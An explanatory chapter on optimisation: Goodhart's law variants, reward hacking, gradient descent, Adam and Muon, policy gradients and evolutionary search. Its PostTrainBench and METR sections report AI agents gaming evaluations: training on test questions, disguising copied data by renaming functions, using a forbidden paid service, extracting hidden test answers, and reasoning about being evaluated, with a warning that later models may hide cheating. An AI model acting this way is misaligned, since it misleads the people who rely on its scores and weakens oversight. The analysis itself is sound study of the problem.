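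*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant is a broader form of the selection effect above. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest is probably not the best, because height leaves out other qualities such as speed and skill. Measuring everyone again won't help, since the tallest player will still be the tallest. The remedy is to expect less from the winner. If quality and error each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best-looking of 100 candidates will appear about 3.5 points above average, but only half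 of that lead will be real. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the size of the discount.

In the extremal variant, the search leaves the range where the proxy worked. Suppose the baker from the first section lets the dough rise for three hours and tries 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 grams of salt. The taste scores are 50, 68, 82, 92 and 98, so more salt looks better. If the baker then maximises salt and uses 10 grams, the score falls to 50, the same as for bread with no salt.

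The causal variant occurs when someone changes the proxy without changing whatever made it a good sign of the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example. Informative answers tend to be better and longer, so a reward model, the fitted scoring model from the previous section, may learn to reward length. Training a language model against that score then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

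In the adversarial variant, somebody with a different goal exploits the proxy. A contractor who is paid according to test accuracy and obtains the plant company's test photographs could write a program that looks up the answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this case out in 2022 because the models in its experiments weren't capable enough to do it, but warned that later ones might be.

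*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful, and that regressional effects may not be what Goodhart had in mind. The second objection seems fair, but the distinctions are useful in practice because the remedies differ. A discount corrects for regressional error, but with that remedy the baker would still use 10 grams of salt.

The harm caused by a gap between the measure and the goal also depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that rare but very large errors make the problem worse. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal.

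Rare errors in the evaluator matter more as a search gets larger. Suppose one candidate program in a thousand triggers a bug that adds 50 points to its score. A search over ten candidates has a 1% chance of including such a program. Over a thousand candidates the chance is 63%, and over ten thousand it is almost certain, so the winner will be a program that triggers the bug. If that program is otherwise average, the search was a waste of time. If it triggers the bug by skipping the hard part of the task, the company ends up with something worse than it started with.

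### Reward hacking in PostTrainBench

The programs in that example hit the bug by accident, but an AI agent can also look for one. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the objective or its measurement, without achieving the goal. Rank and colleagues measured how often agents do this in a realistic piece of AI research.

Each agent received a base model, a language model that has not yet been trained to be a useful assistant. The agent had ten hours on one powerful processor, with internet access, to make the model as good as possible at one benchmark. There were four base models and seven benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice, which made 28 combinations. The leading agents went through all 28 three times.

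Agents could choose any data and training method, but they were not allowed to train on the test questions, change the scoring code or use a different model. Another AI agent read the code from each run and looked for forbidden data and models. If it found a violation, the run received the untrained model's score.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions released by the companies that made them. The gain from 7.5% to 23.2% is less impressive than it looks, because showing the untrained models a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues explain that these models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, which simple training can fix. The next two agents scored 21.6% and 21.4%. Each agent had three runs, with standard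 deviations of one to two and a half points, so the order of the top three could easily be luck.

Newer agents score higher. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% with one of the four base models, compared with 44.8% for the company's own version. Based on the scores that Rank and colleagues report, that base model would reach about 28.7% from worked examples alone, with its weights unchanged.

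In a later round with more agents, the judge flagged contamination 23 times, across five agents. Some agents trained directly on the test questions. Others copied the questions into supposedly new training data, and one agent renamed functions to disguise the copying. After several failed attempts, one agent submitted a model that its makers had already trained.

Some of these violations may not have been deliberate, though the effect on anyone relying on the score is the same. One test's questions were available online under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to identify them as test questions. In another run, it noted that it wasn't allowed to use a paid service, worked unsuccessfully for hours, and then used the service anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text available to the model.

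Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents break the rules more, but their evidence is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags. Kimi K2.5 scored only 10.3% and cheated on four benchmarks. It ran each of the 28 combinations only once, so it broke the rules in at least 4 of 28 runs, which is at least as high a rate as Opus 4.6's. Opus 4.6 may well have cheated more skilfully than Kimi K2.5, but the counts don't show that it cheated more often.

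Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can make mistakes in both directions. The rules also let agents run the benchmark's scoring script as often as they liked while they worked. An agent that trained several versions and submitted the one with the highest score broke no rule, but its score may be partly due to the luck described above.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

If a run contains cheating, somebody has to decide how to score it. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) published a case where that decision changed the result more than twentyfold.

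METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It gives the model software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a ten-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, not the time the model ran.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method that the task rules out. GPT-5.6 Sol did so more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it obtained information about hidden tests through its intermediate submissions, and in another it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

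| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is a reasonable way to measure what the model accomplishes within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this strong. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for doing the work when it only found the answer.

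METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It believes GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have produced different results.

Measured time horizons also depend on the tasks and test software, even when the scoring rule stays the same. In January, METR (2026) changed both and remeasured older models. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models themselves had not changed.

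### Checking a winning candidate

Suppose the plant company has searched through 100 versions, and the winner scores 92.5%, compared with 90% for the old program. Luck alone could produce that lead, as the table of equally good candidates showed.

The company should first test both programs on fresh data, ideally photographs that users took after the search ended. With 4,000 photographs, the typical error in each score is about half a point, so a real lead of 2.5 points should be visible. The company can use the same photographs for only one such test, because if it adjusts the program after a disappointing result and tests again, those photographs have become part of the search.

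The company should then use a second measure that can fail in different ways from the first. For example, botanists could check the app's answers on living plants outdoors. If the new program does better on the photographs but not outdoors, the company has probably improved something other than plant recognition.

Someone should also read the winning program. Suppose it uses the location stored in each photograph, and most pictures of poisonous berries come from one botanical garden. The program would still pass the test on fresh photographs if users kept visiting that garden. A reader who found the line of code that uses the location could remove it and see whether the gain disappeared.

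Some false gains would survive all of these checks. If the botanists who judge the app outdoors also wrote the answer key, and they confuse two species, both measures will count the same wrong answers as correct. If the company never thought about battery use, neither measure will include it. Confirming a gain of a tenth of a point would take a very large number of fresh photographs. People can check a short program by reading it, but not billions of network weights, and reviewers disagree even about code. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the agents and the engineers reviewed the same 286 tasks, and their counts of broken tasks differed by 49.

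A system that can tell when someone is testing it is harder to check, because it might behave well during every test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. The model's cheating was fairly easy to see, which METR found somewhat reassuring. METR warns that if a later model appears to cheat much less, it may only have learned to avoid detection.

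## Searching by following the slope

Once there is an objective and a way to measure it, someone has to choose a search procedure. Nearly all neural networks learn through one family of these procedures. At each step, the computer works out how fast the objective changes with each input, then moves every input a little in the direction that improves the objective.

### Slope, gradient and step

A loaf with no rising time and no salt scores 41 on the baker's taste function. Adding a tenth of a gram of salt raises the score to 42.98, a rate of 19.8 points per gram. With smaller and smaller additions, the rate approaches 20, which is the slope for salt at that recipe. The slope for rising time is 6 points per hour. The gradient is the list of both slopes, (6, 20), and calculus gives it for any recipe:

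gradient of f = (6 − 2x, 20 − 4y)

Gradient ascent repeats one rule:

new input = old input + step size × gradient

With a step size of 0.1, the first step from (0, 0) adds 0.6 hours and 2 grams.

| Steps taken | Recipe (hours, grams) | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (6, 20) | 41 |
| 1 | (0.6, 2.0) | (4.8, 12) | 76.24 |
| 2 | (1.08, 3.2) | (3.84, 7.2) | 89.83 |
| 3 | (1.46, 3.92) | (3.07, 4.32) | 95.31 |
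| 10 | (2.68, 4.97) | (0.64, 0.12) | 99.89 |

The moves get smaller as the hill flattens near the top. A baker who doesn't know the formula can estimate the gradient by baking three loaves per step: one with the current recipe, one with slightly more rising time and one with slightly more salt. Ten steps would take 30 loaves, compared with 121 for the grid search, provided the tasters could reliably notice a tenth of a gram of salt.

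### Why the step size matters

The salt error is y − 5, the distance from the best amount. Putting the gradient into the update rule gives

new salt error = (1 − 4 × step size) × old salt error

so the error shrinks only if the bracket lies between −1 and 1, which requires a step size between 0 and 0.5.

| Step size | Multiplier | Grams of salt, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.2, 0.39, 0.58 |
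| 0.1 | 0.6 | 2, 3.2, 3.92 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 5, 5, 5 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 8, 3.2, 6.08 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 10, 0, 10 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | 12, −4.8, 18.72 |

At 0.4, the amount of salt overshoots the best value but still settles on it. At 0.6, each correction lands further from the best value than the last, and the second gives a negative amount of salt.

Rising time has a multiplier of 1 − 2 × step size, so any step size below 1 would work for it alone. But both inputs share one step size, and the more sharply curved one sets the limit. This can make the search very slow. Suppose a third input affected the taste in the same way as salt but a thousand times more weakly. Halving the error in that input would take about 350 steps even with a step size just below salt's limit of 0.5, and about 1,730 with a step size of 0.1.

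### The next-token loss

A language model's inputs, in the sense of this search, are its weights. Its training data are text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The usual loss is

L(w) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

where w stands for the weights, T is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 50%, that position adds 0.69 to the sum. A probability of 25% adds 1.39, and 1% adds 4.61. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself contains the right answers.

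Small reductions in the loss can take a lot of work. In one example from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), several rounds of tuning lowered a small model's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. This raised the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the right token from 3.7% to 3.8%.

The aim is now to make a number small, so the plus sign in the update rule becomes a minus, and the procedure is called gradient descent.

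### Backpropagation

The baker's way of estimating slopes is too slow for large networks. It takes one measurement for the current candidate and another for each input, so a network with a billion weights would need a billion and one. At a hundredth of a second each, a single step would take almost four months. The estimates would also be slightly wrong. As *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) explains, large changes to an input make the approximation worse, and tiny ones increase the rounding error.

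Backpropagation computes the same slopes exactly, all at once. It uses the chain rule from calculus, multiplying the slopes of linked steps. For example, a toy network with two weights multiplies its input, 2, by the first weight, 3, to get a middle value of 6, then multiplies that by the second weight, 0.5, to get an output of 3. The right answer is 4, and the loss is the squared error, (3 − 4)² = 1.

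The computer now works backwards from the loss:

- The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (3 − 4) = −2.
- The output is the middle value times the second weight, so the slope for the second weight is −2 × 6 = −12.
- The slope for the middle value is −2 × 0.5 = −1.
- The middle value is the input times the first weight, so the slope for the first weight is −1 × 2 = −2.

The calculations for both weights use the −2 from the first line, which the computer calculated only once. In a large network, reusing results this way avoids nearly all of the computation. A step of size 0.01 changes the weights to 3.02 and 0.62, the output to 3.74 and the loss to 0.065.

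A forward pass is one run of the network from input to loss. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing the loss and all its slopes takes less than six times as much computation as a forward pass, and typically two to three times as much. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five times as a common figure. The multiple doesn't grow with the number of weights. The method needs extra memory, though, because the computer has to keep values such as the 6 above until the backward pass uses them.

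### Random batches, momentum and Adam

Computing the exact gradient of the next-token loss would mean reading all the training text, trillions of tokens, before taking one step. Engineers instead estimate it by averaging the gradients for the examples in a random batch. The variance of this estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size, a standard result given in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026). A batch four times as large therefore halves the typical error but takes four times as much computation.

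Momentum reduces the noise further by averaging over recent steps. If g is the latest gradient, the running average m follows

new m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

With β₁ = 0.9, a common choice, each new gradient contributes a tenth of the average. Slopes that keep changing sign largely cancel out, while those that keep the same sign add up.

Adam adds a remedy for weakly curved inputs, like the one that needed hundreds of steps to improve. It keeps a second running average, v, of each slope's square, and divides by its root:

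new v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

new weight = old weight − step size × m / (√v + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero, and a correction compensates for both averages starting at zero. If one weight's slope is always 100 and another's is always 0.01, m/√v is about 1 for both, so both move at the same speed. If a slope alternates between 100 and −100, m stays close to zero and the weight hardly moves. The common version, AdamW, also shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every step, which keeps weights from growing without limit.

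Engineers usually raise the step size gradually at the start of training and lower it towards the end. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) suggests that lowering it helps because noisy steps tend to find wide valleys in the loss, while less noisy ones find deeper places.

The bakery's limit on the step size has a counterpart in neural networks. In general the limit is 2 divided by the curvature, so salt's curvature of 4 gives a limit of 0.5. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) trained networks using all the data at each step instead of random batches. The sharpest curvature rose to about 2 divided by the step size, then stayed near that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell in the long run. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) explains that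 training didn't break down because growing overshoots move the weights towards a region with less curvature. This can't happen in the bakery, where the taste function has the same curvature at every recipe.

### Muon and other newer methods

AdamW rescales each weight separately, but most of a language model's weights belong to matrices, the grids of numbers that transform one layer's values into the next layer's. Muon, a method from 2024, adjusts each matrix as a whole. Mathematicians can split the momentum matrix M into separate directions, each with a strength:

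M = U Σ Vᵀ

Here Σ holds the strengths, and U and V hold the directions. Muon keeps the directions but makes all the strengths roughly equal, so its step is approximately U Vᵀ. This prevents a few strong directions from dominating the update.

Splitting the matrix exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result by repeated matrix multiplication. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which each pass turns a strength s into 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After five passes, strengths of 1 and 0.1 become about 0.70 and 0.71.

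Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of up to 1.2 billion weights, tuning each method separately. They measured speed by how much data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with about 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the lower loss didn't lead to higher scores on standard tests. The models trained on the most data averaged 66.98% with Muon and 67.15% with AdamW.

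Wen and colleagues found that changing only the step size in a widely copied AdamW set-up could double its speed. Many earlier claims that a new method was twice as fast therefore came from comparing it with a badly tuned version of AdamW.

Wen and colleagues extrapolated their results and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion weights. Khona and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA then trained much larger models and found that Muon and a related method, SOAP, reached lower losses than AdamW. One Muon run used a model with 72 billion weights, of which 8 billion are active for any one token.

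An actual run at that size is better evidence than an extrapolation, but the comparison was not entirely even. The 72-billion-weight Muon run used batches twice as large as AdamW's and, unlike the AdamW run, increased the batch size gradually at the start. Khona and colleagues also matched the typical update size across methods instead of tuning each method from scratch. The Muon model averaged 63.5% on coding benchmarks, compared with 59.0% for AdamW, but scored lower on mathematics benchmarks, at 80.8% against 84.0%.

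Batch size may explain part of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues' AdamW example ended up with batches of about half a million tokens, while NVIDIA's batches started at 25 million and grew to 100 million. Khona and colleagues suspect that AdamW's running average of squared slopes works poorly when large batches remove most of the noise.

Muon's extra matrix multiplications also take time. Akhtar and colleagues trained two language models and two image classifiers with both Muon and AdamW, five times each. With equal data, Muon did better in all 20 comparisons. With equal training time, Muon did better on images, but AdamW was 3 to 7% better on language, averaged over the run. Muon's update calculations took more than half of the training time. However, the models were small, and the code was unoptimised and ran on one processor. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which good engineering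 cut the overhead per step to below 10%.

Developers of large models have started to adopt Muon anyway. Citing faster and more stable training, the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for most parts of the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and kept AdamW for the rest.

### Getting stuck

Following the slope finds the top of whichever hill the search starts on, which may be only a local optimum. When minimising a loss, the search may settle in a shallow valley even though a deeper one exists. It can also stall on a plateau, where the slope is almost zero.

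A saddle point is also flat, but the loss still falls in some directions from it. The loss x² − y² has no slope at (0, 0), yet moving along x raises the loss and moving along y lowers it. A search that starts exactly there will never leave. With a step size of 0.1 and a starting point 0.001 away along y, each step multiplies that distance by 1.2, so it takes 38 steps to get one unit away. For most of that time, the loss barely changes and the search appears to have finished.

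Dauphin (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddle points and the plateaus around them are a more serious obstacle to training large networks than poor local optima, which people once expected to make training very hard. A flat point is the bottom of a valley only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. If each direction had an independent 50% chance of curving upwards, the chance of all of them doing so would be 1 in 4 with two inputs and about 1 in 10³⁰ with 100. The directions in a real network aren't independent, so these odds are only an illustration, but with billions of weights there is usually some way down.

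Saddle points also turned out to be fairly easy to leave. The noise from random batches pushes the weights off the flat spot, and Adam enlarges the steps where slopes are consistently small. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) cites experiments on balanced data in which the signs of saddle points disappeared after a few training steps. In its own experiments, on data with few examples of some classes, the networks got stuck at saddle points for the rare classes, though this didn't show in the average over all classes. A method that escaped these saddle points improved accuracy on the rarest class by 20%.

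Training a language model normally ends before its loss reaches a minimum. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that a pretrained model has not reached even a strict local minimum, so moving in some directions would still lower its loss. People decide when to stop training, and nobody knows how far the loss is from the lowest possible value at that point.

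### When the score has no slope

Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions and a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A tiny change to the weights usually leaves the answer and its score unchanged. Occasionally the answer changes between right and wrong and the score jumps, but neither case gives a useful slope.

The way round this is to change what the search maximises. A language model picks its answers at random according to probabilities, and those probabilities change smoothly with the weights. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) therefore takes the probability of a right answer as the objective. More generally, the objective J is the average reward over the answers the model might give:

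J = Σ π(y) × r(y)

where π(y) is the probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward and the sum covers all possible answers. Researchers call the model a policy in this setting, which is why they write π. The slope of log π is the slope of π divided by π, and substituting this gives the policy-gradient formula:

gradient of J = average of [ r(y) × gradient of log π(y) ]

The average is over answers drawn from the model, so a computer can estimate it by generating some answers and scoring them. The formula requires the slope of the log probability, which backpropagation computes, but not the slope of r.

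Suppose a model has a single weight w and gives the right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is currently 20%. The slope of the log probability is 1 − p = 0.8 for the right answer and −p = −0.2 for the wrong one. The model generates five answers, one of them right. The right answer has a reward of 1 and the wrong ones have a reward of 0, so the estimated gradient is (1 × 0.8 + 4 × 0)/5 = 0.16. With a step size of 1, w rises by 0.16 and p rises from 20% to 22.7%.

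Developers usually compare each answer with the others in its group. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives the common version, which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right answer gets (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. The update now raises the probability of the right answer and directly lowers that of the wrong ones. The comparison also makes the estimates less noisy.

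If all five answers are wrong, however, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens 33% of the time if each answer has a 20% chance of being right, and 99.5% of the time if the chance is one in a thousand. So policy gradients can improve a skill that the model sometimes shows, but they are slow to start when it almost never succeeds.

*RISE* (2026) points out that common training methods give every token in an answer the same credit. If a model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right result, the update makes the mistake more likely too.

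The reward, r in the formula, comes from outside this procedure, which has no rule for choosing it. *ReSyn* (2026) uses a separate checker for each question, and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a reward that compares the answer with a reference answer. In other cases, the reward comes from a model fitted to people's choices. *Soft-SVeRL* also describes right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics and code as reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the model. That depends on how sound the checker is, and in METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted expected answers from hidden code.

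### What people choose

People choose nearly everything about a training run except the weights, which gradient descent sets. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on a later model, gives an unusually full list of these choices for one real run.

| Choice | What DeepSeek chose |
|---|---|
| Loss | next-token prediction, plus a small penalty for using some parts of the network too unevenly |
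| Data | 45 trillion tokens, with seven from text-only data for each one from data that include images |
| Architecture | 40 layers with 552 billion weights, plus 196 billion in a separate memory |
| Search procedure | Muon for most weight matrices, AdamW for many of the remaining weights, a third method for the largest tables |
| Batch size | 100.6 million tokens |
| Step size | a gradual rise to 0.00026 over 2,000 steps, then a cut to a tenth of that between 28 and 40 trillion tokens |
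| Stopping point | 45 trillion tokens, or about 447,000 steps |

Each row contains further decisions. For the data, DeepSeek filtered out text written by weaker AI models and poor machine translations because they mostly repeat information found elsewhere. It also asked experts to help define what counts as good text.

These choices can matter more than the search procedure. DeepSeek used standard methods for the later training stages, which include learning from rewards, and attributes essentially all of the improvement to better tasks, data and practice environments. This is the company's judgement of its own model, but it fits Wen and colleagues' finding that a better search procedure often brings only a modest gain.

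### A low loss is not the goal

People minimise next-token loss to get a model that answers questions, writes working code or translates a letter. But the loss rewards predicting whatever text comes next, including common mistakes. Where the training text repeats a popular myth, a model that repeats it too will score better than one that corrects it. A low loss also doesn't guarantee that the trained system pursues what its training rewarded.

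The loss is still a useful proxy, because models with much lower losses tend to be much more capable. It is less reliable for choosing between two good models that developers will train further. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites evidence that, beyond some point, training for longer lowers the loss but makes the model worse after developers adapt it to a task.

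The choice between Muon and AdamW can have the same effect. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 to 600 million weights with each method, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a narrower subject, such as mathematics questions). They measured how well each model learned the new subject and how much worse it became at predicting the original kind of text. Muon always reached the lower loss before fine-tuning. With little data in this first stage, its models were also better after fine-tuning, but with more data the AdamW models overtook them. On the mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per weight for the smallest models and at 10 for the largest.

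Using a different method for the second stage may not solve this. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that models forget least when developers fine-tune them with the method used in the first stage. Li and colleagues found the same for models trained with AdamW, but neither method was consistently better for those trained with Muon.

DeepSeek's run used about 80 tokens per weight, well past the point where AdamW overtook Muon in the 600-million-weight models. If the trend held at the size of DeepSeek's model, choosing Muon for its lower loss would have produced a worse model after fine-tuning. But DeepSeek's model is about 900 times larger than any that Li and colleagues tested and has a different architecture, so their results don't show that DeepSeek chose badly.

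## Searching by trying candidates and keeping the best

Many problems have no slope to follow. Suppose the baker must also choose between wheat, rye and spelt. There is no small step from wheat towards rye, so the score has no slope for that input. Computer programs have the same problem, because changing one character usually breaks a program instead of making it slightly better or worse. In other cases a slope may exist, but nobody can compute it because the score comes from baking a loaf or running someone else's software.

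Even a neural network can have an objective that is hard to optimise with gradients. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) rewards a model according to how well its answer to a question fits with a second answer about its own knowledge. Ordinary gradient training works on one example at a time, so the paper uses a method that needs only the final score.

In all the methods in this section, the computer repeatedly proposes one or more candidates, scores them, and selects what to build on. The methods differ in how much each new proposal depends on earlier results.

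### Random search

Random search learns nothing from past trials. It draws every candidate at random from the whole search space and remembers the best. Each draw has a 5% chance of landing in the best 5% of the space, so the chance that at least one of 60 draws does so is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

In the bakery, the best 5% of recipes score 97.75 or more. A baker who knows nothing about bread therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one that good by baking 60 random recipes.

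The 95% figure holds for any objective and any number of inputs, but being in the best 5% means less as inputs are added. With one input, a range covering 5% of the space is narrow, but with twenty, a box containing 5% of the space covers 86% of each input's range, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. A candidate in that box may be far from the best value of every input.

### Hill climbing

Hill climbing builds on the best candidate so far. The baker starts with no rising time and no salt, tries changing each input by one unit, moves to the best neighbour and repeats. The score rises from 41 to 59, 73, 83, 89, 94, 97, 99 and finally 100. This takes 20 loaves, including those that confirm no neighbour of (3, 5) is better.

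The taste function has only one hill. Suppose a new flour makes good bread after either a short or a long rise:

| Hours | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 92 | 95 | 96 | 94 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 98 |

A baker who starts at one hour climbs to three hours and stops, because two hours and four hours both taste worse. Seven hours makes a better loaf, but hill climbing doesn't find it because it never accepts the worse loaves in between.

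A common remedy is to jump to a random untested point and climb again, which Wolpert and Macready mention in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Here, half of the starting times lead to the seven-hour loaf, so three independent random starts have an 88% chance of finding it. But on a landscape with thousands of hills, most starts lead to mediocre peaks.

### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse candidate, which lets it cross a dip. It tries a random neighbour and always moves there if the score is higher. If the score is lower, it moves with probability

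P(accept) = e^(−loss / temperature)

where the loss is the number of points given up. The temperature is a setting that starts high and falls during the search. Moving from three hours to four costs 2 points. At temperature 4, the baker accepts that loss with probability 0.61, and at temperature 1 with probability 0.14. At temperature 0.25 the probability is about 0.0003, and the method has practically become hill climbing.

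The search can therefore wander between hills early on and settle on one later. Someone has to choose the starting temperature and how fast it falls, and the right values depend on the units of the score. If the tasters marked bread from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, the same dip would be 0.02, and the baker would accept it 98% of the time even at temperature 1.

### Evolutionary algorithms

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidates instead of one. They make new candidates by mutation, which changes one parent slightly, and often by crossover, which combines two. Researchers in this field call the objective the fitness function.

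Crossover can join the strengths of two mediocre candidates. A loaf with three hours of rising and one gram of salt scores 68, and one with nine hours and five grams scores 64. A child with the first loaf's rising time and the second's salt scores 100. The opposite combination scores 32, and selection discards it. Crossover works well here because salt and rising time affect the taste independently. If the right amount of salt depended on the rising time, crossover would be less likely to help.

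The selection rule determines how quickly the population settles. *LLM-Driven Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Algorithms* (Laskaris, Brasher and colleagues, 2026) compares several such rules. In one, 4 parents produce 16 offspring, and the best 4 of all 20 survive. In another, 8 parents produce 16 offspring, and the best 8 offspring replace the parents, even if a parent was better. Discarding good parents slows the search but makes it less likely to get stuck at a local optimum.

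NASA used evolutionary algorithms to design a radio antenna for the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission. The engineers chose the evolutionary technique, its settings and the antenna's basic form, a single wire. They also needed a simulator good enough to score a shape before anyone built it. The computer could then search through potentially millions of designs, far more than an engineer could try by cutting and bending wire.

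*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes two algorithms that represented the antenna in different ways and had different fitness functions. Engineers built the best antenna from each and were testing them for flight when the mission's requirements changed. They responded with minimal changes to the algorithms, and the satellites were launched on 22 March 2006. The computer worked out the shape of the wire, but people had to state what the antenna must do and revise that when the mission changed.

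Evolution can also tune the settings of a training run. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that trains several copies of a language model side by side, replaces some copies with others and mutates their settings. A population of 16 reached higher accuracy than a population of 8 and tried about 1.8 times as many settings. But the reported accuracy is the highest that any member scored in a single evaluation, so part of the larger population's lead may be luck.

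### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy learns from the whole population, including the failures. It keeps one central candidate w, such as a recipe or a network's list of weights. In each round it makes N variants by adding random noise, so that variant n is w + σεₙ. Here εₙ is a list of random numbers, one for each input, and σ sets the size of the changes. After scoring the variants, it moves the centre:

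new w = old w + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ

Zₙ is the score of variant n minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation, and α sets the step size. The update moves the centre towards variants that scored above average and away from those that scored below.

Suppose the baker's current recipe is (1, 2), which scores 78. With σ = 1 and four conveniently tidy draws of noise, one round looks like this:

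| Noise (hours, grams) | Recipe | Score | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (2, 3) | 91 | 1.26 |
| (+1, −1) | (2, 1) | 67 | −0.63 |
| (−1, +1) | (0, 3) | 83 | 0.63 |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 1) | 59 | −1.26 |

The weighted average of the noise is (0.32, 0.95). With α = 1, the new recipe is (1.32, 2.95), which scores 88.75. Keeping the best variant would have given 91, and α = 2 would have given 95.7. The update adds about three times as much salt, in grams, as rising time, in hours. The true gradient at (1, 2) is (4, 12), which points in the same direction, though the baker never calculated a slope. Real random draws would give only a rough estimate of that direction.

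*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method also works on objectives that jump, because the update follows the slope of the average score near w. For example, a single model's answer to a sum is either right or wrong, but the share of its variants that get the sum right changes gradually as w moves.

### Evolution strategies for language models

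In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to all the weights of seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights each, using only 30 variants per round. Researchers had long assumed that it could not handle billions of weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues say earlier work needed 10,000 or more variants per round for much smaller models, though Sarkar and colleagues say the best-known earlier study used at most 1,440.

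The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points. GRPO, the policy-gradient method that compares each answer with others in its group, gained about 21 points, and PPO, an older policy-gradient method, gained 17.9. All three used the same number of training evaluations.

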